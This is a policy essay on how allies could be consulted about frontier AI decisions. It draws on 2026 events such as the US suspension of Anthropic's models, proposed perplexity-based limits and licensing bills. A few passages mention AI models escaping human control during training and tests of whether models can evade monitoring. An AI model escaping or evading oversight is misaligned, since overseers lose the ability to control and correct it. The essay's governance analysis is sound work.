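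According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission first responded that emergency measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners. Newman (2026) reported in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, also described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to learn from the episode and diversify their suppliers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Michael Geist wanted Canada to ask for more. He proposed a legal assurance that Washington would judge Canadian firms by the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, priority over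 other allies.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, happened to be meeting that week in Évian-les-Bains in France. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, several delegations raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. They spoke mainly with Lutnick, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. On Wednesday the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led further talks with the other leaders and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A White House official said the president's team had an open line of communication with allies.

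Allied governments could discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which met on the Thursday of the same week, but to discuss AI access they had to approach the commerce secretary at a dinner.

The letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but Chatham House notes that it gave access only to American organisations. Insiders had told The Next Web to expect Trump to lift the ban for everyone rather than exempt a single country, and that happened four days after the letter. It is unclear whether allied pressure sped this up, but Anthropic's new safeguards seem the more likely cause.

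By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Fable was available again and the dispute was about Mythos. Stanciuc, writing two days before the summit, expected the subject to come up in informal conversations but hardly at all on the official agenda. Only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed to evaluate Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that AI had changed the threats NATO faces and that the alliance had to adapt.

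Axios reported that the EU had meanwhile sent a delegation to the United States to work out the scope of a regular technology dialogue, how often it would meet and at what level, with frontier models among the subjects. Of everything that followed the suspension, this comes closest to a standing channel for consultation, although a Commission spokesman said the EU's own laws were not up for negotiation. An official of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a NATO member, made the plainest request for consultation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to take part in controlling such technologies rather than simply have controls imposed on them.

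### Who had control, and when allies could have been heard

Anthropic, like other developers that run models on their own servers, had custody and positive control of its models. Between 12 and 30 June it needed the government's permission to serve foreigners, much as an allied bomber crew needs the Americans to release the weapon. But a licence would only have allowed Anthropic to serve foreigners, and the export rules did not require it to do so.

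Both Anthropic and the Commerce Department had negative control. The department's control depended on the company obeying a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties, rather than on a coded lock or guarded vault. Anthropic complied within hours, though it disputed the reasons. The order applied only to foreigners, but the company disabled the models for Americans too because it could not separate the two groups. Allied governments had neither positive nor negative control, even where their own agencies depended on the models.

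The allies also wanted access to continue when the United States suspended it in June 2026, so a veto, which can only block use, would not have helped them. The closer nuclear parallel is non-nuclear allies' other old fear, that Washington would withhold a capability they had come to rely on during a crisis.

Lutnick's signing of the letter of 12 June was an identifiable government decision, and the time to consult allies was before he signed. About a day passed between Jassy's call and the directive, which was long enough to phone London, Ottawa and Brussels, though probably too short to convene a committee of 32 countries. If the National Security Agency had been pressing for controls since before the launch, officials could have begun consulting allies sooner, at least about what should happen to their access to the models in an emergency.

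Two weeks later, lack of time was no longer much of an excuse. Before the letter of 26 June, the administration had heard at Évian what the allies wanted. This was consultation in the loosest sense, but the administration then exempted only American organisations.

The suspension is seriously limited as a comparison with nuclear use, because the United States withdrew a service rather than using AI against anyone. Users lost access to two models for 18 days, and the government could reverse a mistaken decision. A closer equivalent to nuclear use may be work that Chatham House mentions in passing: Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Unlike the suspension, such an operation does not interrupt allies' service when it begins, so they may not notice it.

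## Continuous use instead of a rare decision

The first premise was that there is an identifiable decision to consult about. It fits nuclear attacks, which have taken place on only two days, 6 and 9 August 1945. But it fits AI less well because a deployed model answers requests all day, and a promise to consult allies on its use could refer to any of several decisions.

### Seven decisions to choose from

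From the start of a model's training to its retirement, a developer or a government makes at least seven kinds of decisions that allies might want to hear about. The frequencies here are rough estimates for one leading developer.

| Decision | How often | Would allies notice without being told? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | A few times a year | No |
| Beginning internal deployment | Once per model, often with access widening in stages | No |
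| Releasing a model to the public | Several times a year | Yes, the same day |
| Publishing the weights | Once per model, if at all | Yes, the same day |
| Granting new permissions or tools | As often as weekly | Only if it changes the public product |
| Putting a model to military use | Anything from one operation to constant use | Usually not |
| Withdrawing access | Rarely | Yes, if they were using the model |

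Public release is the easiest of these to write into an agreement because it has a date and an announcement, but it may not be the most important. A model that can only answer questions becomes considerably more dangerous once its operator lets it run programs, send messages or change files on a network, even though its weights stay the same. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken control of AGI development, and proposes a board with legal power to approve or reject key decisions, particularly new training runs and wider permissions. Both are sensible points to choose because they come before most of the harm a model could do.

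Publishing the weights resembles a nuclear launch in that the developer cannot undo it. Withdrawing access can also be a distinct act, as in June 2026, when the US government did it with a single letter.

Military use is the hardest to define. AI Frontiers points out that AI is not itself a weapon and that its common military applications are likely to be things like decision support. An analyst might ask a model to summarise intercepted messages fifty times a day. Each request is a military use, but no ally would want to discuss any of them, though an ally probably would want to discuss a cyber operation against another country's power grid. A government has to order an operation like that, so the premise of an identifiable decision may hold fairly well for the largest military uses.

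### How many consultations fit into a year

Suppose one developer releases six major models a year and allies get 14 days to discuss each. If held one after another, the discussions would take 84 days, a little under a quarter of the year. A standing committee could manage that. With three such developers, the total would rise to 252 days, and the committee would probably have to discuss several models at once.

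Suppose the first developer also updates its models every week, and allies get two days for each update. That takes 104 days a year, most of them spent on changes too small to interest a minister. Delegates would presumably begin to approve updates without reading them, and might do the same with an important one.

Consulting on individual requests is impossible. At one second per request, a committee working day and night would need more than 11 days to look at a million requests, and the largest services receive many times that number in a day. Other plausible assumptions would change the totals for releases and updates, but not this conclusion.

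### Nuclear policy is continuous too

The contrast with nuclear weapons is less stark than it appears from these numbers, because governments make nuclear policy all the time. According to NATO, allied aircraft are available for nuclear missions at various levels of readiness, and Britain has assigned its nuclear forces to the protection of the alliance since 1962. Britain also keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. Officials have to keep deciding where the bombs should be, how soon the aircraft could take off, which kinds of target to plan for and what the crews should rehearse.

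Michaels found that the Nuclear Planning Group dealt with questions like these during the Cold War, not with requests to use nuclear weapons. So the nuclear consultation that allies practised year after year hardly depended on a single decision to use the weapons.

The AI counterpart to consulting allies about nuclear use would be consulting them about standing policy, such as who may use a model, what permissions it may have and which military tasks need special approval. One agreed rule would cover millions of requests that allies could never discuss one by one.

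Allies would still find it harder to agree on a standing policy for AI than for nuclear weapons. NATO's members could leave awkward questions about nuclear use open because no commander ever needed the answers. A rule on AI applies from the first day, so the company or agency following it must decide right away what its vague phrases mean, and allies may soon discover that they understood those phrases differently. The rule would also go out of date faster. NATO last updated its nuclear policy in 2024, based on a 2022 strategic document, and several generations of frontier models can appear in two years.

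Continuous use therefore weakens consultation on individual uses much more than consultation on policy. Even in NATO, allies were never certain to be heard before a particular nuclear use. With an AI system in continuous use, they would mostly lose that chance, though they might keep something like it for major military operations.

### Triggers

Governments can take a middle course between consulting on every update and consulting only on general policy by agreeing on a trigger, a defined event that obliges one of them to notify or consult the others. The emergencies that Canada and the United States defined in 1965 had the opposite effect, ending the duty to consult.

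Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the technical staff of a government AGI project report to its leaders at regular intervals (for example, every quarter), whenever "effective compute" has grown by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. A government could use the same three triggers for reports to allies.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, the same chips count double. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If allies consulted at the same intervals, they would meet six times under a doubling rule, three times under a fourfold rule and twice under a sixfold rule as effective compute grew a hundredfold.

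A fixed threshold of raw compute is simpler to write down but becomes outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. His successor revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An agreement with allies that used Biden's threshold would not have covered those models.

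A list of abilities, such as breaking into a power company's systems without help, comes closest to what allies fear. But it needs an agreed test and score. Hastings-Woodhouse found that the companies' own thresholds were not always well defined. xAI, the only company that had named its tests, had not said which scores would prompt which responses. Tests also become less useful over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

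A trigger for consultation can be fairly crude. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting an ability set well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders hear about the ability early. Holding an unnecessary meeting does allies much less harm than missing a necessary one, at least until unnecessary meetings become as frequent as the weekly ones in the example above.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

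In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a single number that might serve as a trigger. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

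Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction of this kind underlies the advances in AI, and that developers could use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

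Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would agree on a common limit and promise not to cross it until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify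 where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

A number like this would be useful to allies because a developer can measure it before the later phases of training and long before any release, even on a model it never intends to sell. But the proposal is for an agreement among AI companies, so allied governments would need a separate promise that someone would tell them when a model approached the limit.

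Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the figures and the idea of shared measures, and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later, reward-based phase of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

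The gap can last for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A consultation agreement based on loss alone might have triggered no meeting in that time.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a developer could adjust its training, at almost no expense, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) describes Anthropic's related worry that laboratories held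 at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

Companies' loss scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2.0, the average loss per token is 2.0 for a model that treats the word as one token and 1.0 for a model that splits it into two. OpenAI staff answered that this was not hard to correct. The correction is easy if everyone agrees to use the same text and count by the word, but at present each company measures loss on its own data.

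Kaplan's objections are weaker against a consultation trigger than against a limit. A company has a strong reason to manipulate a score that would force it to stop work, but less reason if it only has to inform some governments. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so their positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan would add a score for ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

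According to Faisal, Kaplan writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. This suggests that allies should treat a very low loss as a good reason to call a meeting, but should not cancel a meeting prompted by another measure just because the loss is high.

### Improvement without a clear step

Even a good measure may offer no obvious threshold. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would have taken four and a half years at the older rate but takes about eight months at the newer one. Diplomats who had chosen 0.70 in 2025 as a comfortably distant threshold would have overestimated how long it would take to reach. The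 curve also doesn't show the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

However, a trigger does not need a natural step. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, but speed limits work because drivers and police agree on the number and on how to measure speed. Agreement on measurement is weaker for AI. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Near a threshold, a small measurement error could determine whether allies are told anything.

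Small updates could also add up to a large change without triggering a consultation, if the trigger depends only on the size of the latest update. Suppose a developer improves a model by 1 per cent a week on some agreed measure. No single update would look important, but after a year the model would be 68 per cent better. The agreement should therefore require a new consultation once the model has changed enough from the last version that allies discussed.

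Regular dates avoid the problem of steps. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to improve its models' capabilities and 19 per cent to serve customers. They intend the disclosures as a basis for slowing AI down, but the same figures would let allies see a company shift its effort towards stronger models before those models existed.

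Companies would have reasons to argue over what belongs in which category. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They prefer a rule that wrongly counts some harmless work to one that misses important work.

Scheduled reports also leave gaps. If they arrive every quarter, allies may wait three months to hear of an ability that appeared just after the last one. Hastings-Woodhouse combines scheduled reports with event triggers because each covers gaps the other leaves.

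### Models that never leave the building

Internal deployment is a harder case because allies might not know there was anything to discuss. Anthropic's chart of 4 December included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. At least three months passed before the public saw where the August model stood, and Anthropic published the chart in response to a competitor. A rule tied to public release would not have required consultation on any of the three models.

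Allies have reasons to care about a model with no outside users. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several dangers of internal use: someone could steal the weights, the developer could misuse the model, or the model could speed up AI research beyond what people can follow. A sufficiently powerful model might even escape human control before its training finished.

Internal use could trigger a duty to notify allies if the parties define when that use begins. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a fixed period before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Whatever the wait achieves, a company that observes it has to record when training ended and when research use began, and the duty to notify could start on either date.

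Developers have some latitude in setting both dates, because they often continue training a model after staff start trying it out, and they cannot test a model without using it. A simple rule would be to notify allies when anyone outside the teams that train and test a model first gets access to it. The rule would require notice of some harmless trials, but developers could not easily evade it by calling ordinary use a test.

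Allies would still depend on the developer to report honestly. According to Faisal, Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors within the companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders cannot reach. Auditors could confirm to allied governments that a trigger had gone off without giving them the model or its technical secrets. This would work less well if the US government ran the model itself on classified networks, because it could keep auditors out and allies would have to take its word that no trigger had gone off.

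## Control by private companies

The second premise, that a government makes the decision, holds for American nuclear weapons because only the president can order their use. Private contractors run the weapons laboratories and build the missiles, but they could not stop a strike they objected to.

Private companies own frontier models and make most of the decisions about them. A U.S. promise to consult allies on AI would therefore cover only the decisions that the U.S. government makes. The government took on more of these decisions during 2026, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

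### Who decides what

By default, a developer releases a model when its own policy allows it to. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the new model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the result, and set the model's price and safeguards.

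President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the government a role in how companies release powerful models, though companies take part voluntarily. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may select those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises mandatory licensing.

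Much of what worries allies falls outside this process. The test concerns hacking, so a model that was dangerous in some other way might not count as covered. The 30 days come just before the first release outside the company, when its staff may already have used the model for months. The order assigns the work to the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments, in consultation with Commerce, but does not mention the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to join or if the review is too short to find the risks.

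In late June, before the process was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but on 26 June it released it to around 20 companies instead. It objected publicly that such a process kept the best tools from "global partners", among others. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

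Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which companies were taking part, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Accounts from July also conflict. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The partner lists in question included those for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

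On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House and agreed to the finished arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration chose not to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the standards, then under negotiation, would also clarify who gets access abroad. Washington and the companies may therefore have settled that question in a document that allies cannot read, unless one of the parties has shown it to them.

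By late 2026 authority was divided roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Would a promise from Washington cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The company | No |
| Beginning internal deployment | The company | No |
| Releasing a model to the public | The company, often after a government review | Only if officials ask for a delay or a change |
| Choosing who gets early access | The company and the government, in disputed proportions | In part |
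| Setting the terms of military use | The company and the Pentagon, by contract | Only the Pentagon's side |
| Carrying out a military operation | The government | Yes |
| Cutting off foreign users | Either of them | Only if the government does it |

### Anthropic's refusal

The best-documented case of a company refusing a government was a dispute over the terms of military use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws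 on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the second day.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's technology chief ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. According to Lawfare's summary, the government defended these measures by citing distrust of the company and a fear that undisclosed guardrails in its products could endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic called the measures retaliation and sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

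The courts reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. The judge held, in a ruling quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), that the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticising its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the decision as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

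Throughout the dispute, the government punished Anthropic for refusing but did not force it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. A president who orders a nuclear strike has positive control and doesn't need the manufacturer's agreement. With AI, the government may need the developer's agreement, at least while the developer holds the weights and sets the conditions of use.

One company's refusal is still a weak obstacle, because it blocks a military use only if no other company with a comparable model will permit that use. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for work on the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A NATO host country that grounds its own aircraft is in a similar position, since the United States can send others.

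U.S. allies also should not expect companies to refuse U.S. government requests on their behalf. Anthropic's clause on mass surveillance protected Americans but not citizens of allied countries such as Germany and Canada. Germany would have to get the same protection for its citizens from Washington or negotiate it with each company.

### How far Washington can speak for the companies

There is a good argument that private control matters less than it seems. Twice in June the government got a leading developer to withhold a model, first with the export-control letter to Anthropic and then with a request to OpenAI. OpenAI had reason to treat the request as an order because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the result is in effect a licensing system.

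If so, the US government could promise to consult allies before it cleared a covered model, and expect the developer to wait. The 14-day discussion imagined earlier would fit into a full 30-day review if officials told allies about the model in roughly the first two weeks.

But the legal basis for these powers is weak. Lawyers dispute whether the export rules cover access to a model, and the June order disclaims any power to license. Lawmakers have called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", as Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The Commerce Department has a firmer option than a letter to one company. Mayer Brown pointed out in June that the department could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that all developers would know which models it covered.

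A developer that lost patience could sue and win quickly. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures in March and won a preliminary injunction against some of them that same month. If a court granted a similar injunction in a dispute over a release, the developer could release the model while allies were still discussing it, and Washington would unintentionally break its promise.

The evidence so far suggests that Washington can usually get a company to stop or delay a release. There is much less sign that it can make a company provide a model on terms the company rejects. The June order leaves training and internal deployment to the developers, and officials cannot consult allies about a model they themselves have not heard of. For now, allies need to deal with Washington on access and military use, and with the companies on nearly everything that happens before a release.

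### Companies as parties to consultation

The quickest remedy is to make agreements with the companies themselves. Few agreements would be needed, because the Center for American Progress counts only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clear leaders among American developers. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, access to major new models before and after their public release. Allies could ask for similar access and for notice when a large training run or internal deployment begins.

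Such agreements would need no act of Congress, and they would cover decisions that a promise from Washington would not. But a company cannot guarantee that it will do something its own government may forbid. On 12 June Anthropic had 90 minutes at most to act on the government's demand. If it had been obliged to consult allies, it would have had time to telephone them but not to wait for their views. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could trigger a licence requirement. On that reading, a detailed technical briefing for foreign officials might need a licence too.

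A company's commitment is less durable than a government's. New owners or managers can change a policy, and a new developer that has signed no commitment can overtake the companies that signed one. Companies would be most useful in consultation as sources of information, but they should not have a vote, because they would be judging their own products.

### A licensing law

Congress could instead give the decision to the federal government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were pending in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

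Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act seems to shift the least decision-making power from companies to the government. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would presumably keep deciding for themselves unless the regulator stepped in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would intervene earlier, during development, by placing government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

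Approval of the kind in the MONITOR Act would give allies a dated government decision before release, which they do not get now. Evaluators inside the companies would help with internal deployment, because the US government would then know enough to tell allies about it. But a licensing law does not by itself require the regulator to consult anyone abroad, and it may not even allow the regulator to act on what allies say. If the law required the regulator to approve every model that passed certain tests, the regulator could not refuse one because the Netherlands objected, unless Congress had made the security of allies a ground for refusal.

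The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any order restricting a model, and perhaps a way for Congress to override such an order. That is sensible protection against a president who uses licences to reward friends and punish critics. But a judge could then lift a restriction that the US government had agreed with its allies, a complication that does not arise with the release of a nuclear weapon. Like the export-control letter in June, a licensing law would give the state only negative control.

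### A government-run project

A project run by the US government would come closest to the nuclear arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might be able to create one under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government control the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept national defence contracts. The project could in effect end private frontier training by taking most of the available compute, without nationalising any company. Whether the law allows this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

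If the US government held the model weights, its promise to consult could cover training and internal deployment as well as use. But a promise from the president alone would not bind the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, so Congress would have to write consultation into the board's duties.

Allies would also learn less about the technology if it were developed in a classified project. They now learn a good deal from companies that publish test results, sell their models abroad and contradict the government in public. For example, they learned from OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 preview that Washington had asked for the limits. A classified project would produce few such accounts, and allies would depend on the same government to tell them when there was something to discuss and then to consult them about it.

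A licensing law that explicitly named US allies would probably serve them better than a government-run project, because it would give them a government to deal with and leave the companies as a second source of information. Until Congress passes such a law, allies can ask the US government for a promise about the decisions it already makes, and ask the leading developers for notice of the other decisions.

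## Allies as customers, suppliers and competitors

The third premise, that the parties' stake is security and not trade, was never entirely true of nuclear weapons, although no sale depended on whether a president authorised their use in a crisis. Nobody sold warheads to allies, but the allies who agreed to carry them needed aircraft, many of which were American. In 2022 Germany decided to buy 35 F-35 fighters, largely so that its crews could keep carrying American bombs after its Tornados retired. In the 1960s Washington pressed West Germany to buy American arms to offset the cost of keeping US troops there, and the allies have argued ever since about who pays for the common defence.

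A frontier model is itself for sale. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the dilemma for countries that have to buy such models abroad. If they build their public services, industries and armed forces around American AI, the United States can cut them off or worsen the terms. If they hold back to avoid this, they fall behind countries with better AI.

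The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work when the June order cut off their access. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so they cannot have depended on it heavily, but Britain has no frontier model of its own to use instead.

### How trade interferes with consultation

Talks about a valuable product tend to spread to other goods. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave an example in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Britain and the United States had agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal that included new data centres. In December 2025 the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations. OpenAI then backed away from its part of the data-centre plans, citing energy prices and copyright rules.

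Washington may also attach conditions to cooperation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If it did adopt this position, Washington might object to allies forming their own group to agree on a common view of AI.

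Commercial competition also makes it harder for allies to trust each other's security concerns. Suppose France asked for two more weeks of tests before the release of a new Claude model. French officials might be sincerely worried about hacking, but Washington could not easily tell, because French politicians responded to the June order by calling for faster support for Mistral, a Paris company that builds competing models, as The Next Web reported. France would have similar trouble with an American security warning that happened to favour American sales. Separate meetings for defence officials and trade ministers would help a little, but the release of a general-purpose model belongs in both, because the same model can write invoices and find security flaws.

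The information that allies need about AI is often worth money too, whereas no Dutch company could have profited from learning how many American bombs were in the Netherlands. *A Blueprint* notes that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, which are worth much less once competitors know them. An ally trying to judge how soon a dangerous ability might arrive would want to know about planned training runs, new methods and release dates, and so would competitors.

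Leicht told 80,000 Hours that companies a few months behind the leaders can save effort by imitating what works at the frontier, partly by distillation. A leak from an allied ministry to a national AI company could therefore shorten an American lead. Anthropic priced its public share offering on 18 November, so a foreign official who knew of an unannounced delay might have information that would move the share price. Governments handle commercial secrets in arms procurement, so the difficulty is manageable, but companies would have good reason to share test results without the methods.

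Delays also cost money. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, close to You and Bye's figure for August. Suppose new models would bring in a tenth of this, or $10 billion a year, and the companies hold them back for 14 days while allies discuss them. That would defer $10 billion × 14/365, or about $380 million, in revenue.

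The loss might be smaller, because customers would keep using older models. According to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), Anthropic launched the tier that included Fable at $50 per million output tokens, against $25 for its older Opus models. If customers used the older models just as much at half the price, the companies would lose about half of the $380 million. But a developer's lead is temporary. If a competitor can follow about four months behind, as in the case Leicht discusses, 14 days is more than a tenth of the time that the developer has the best product to itself.

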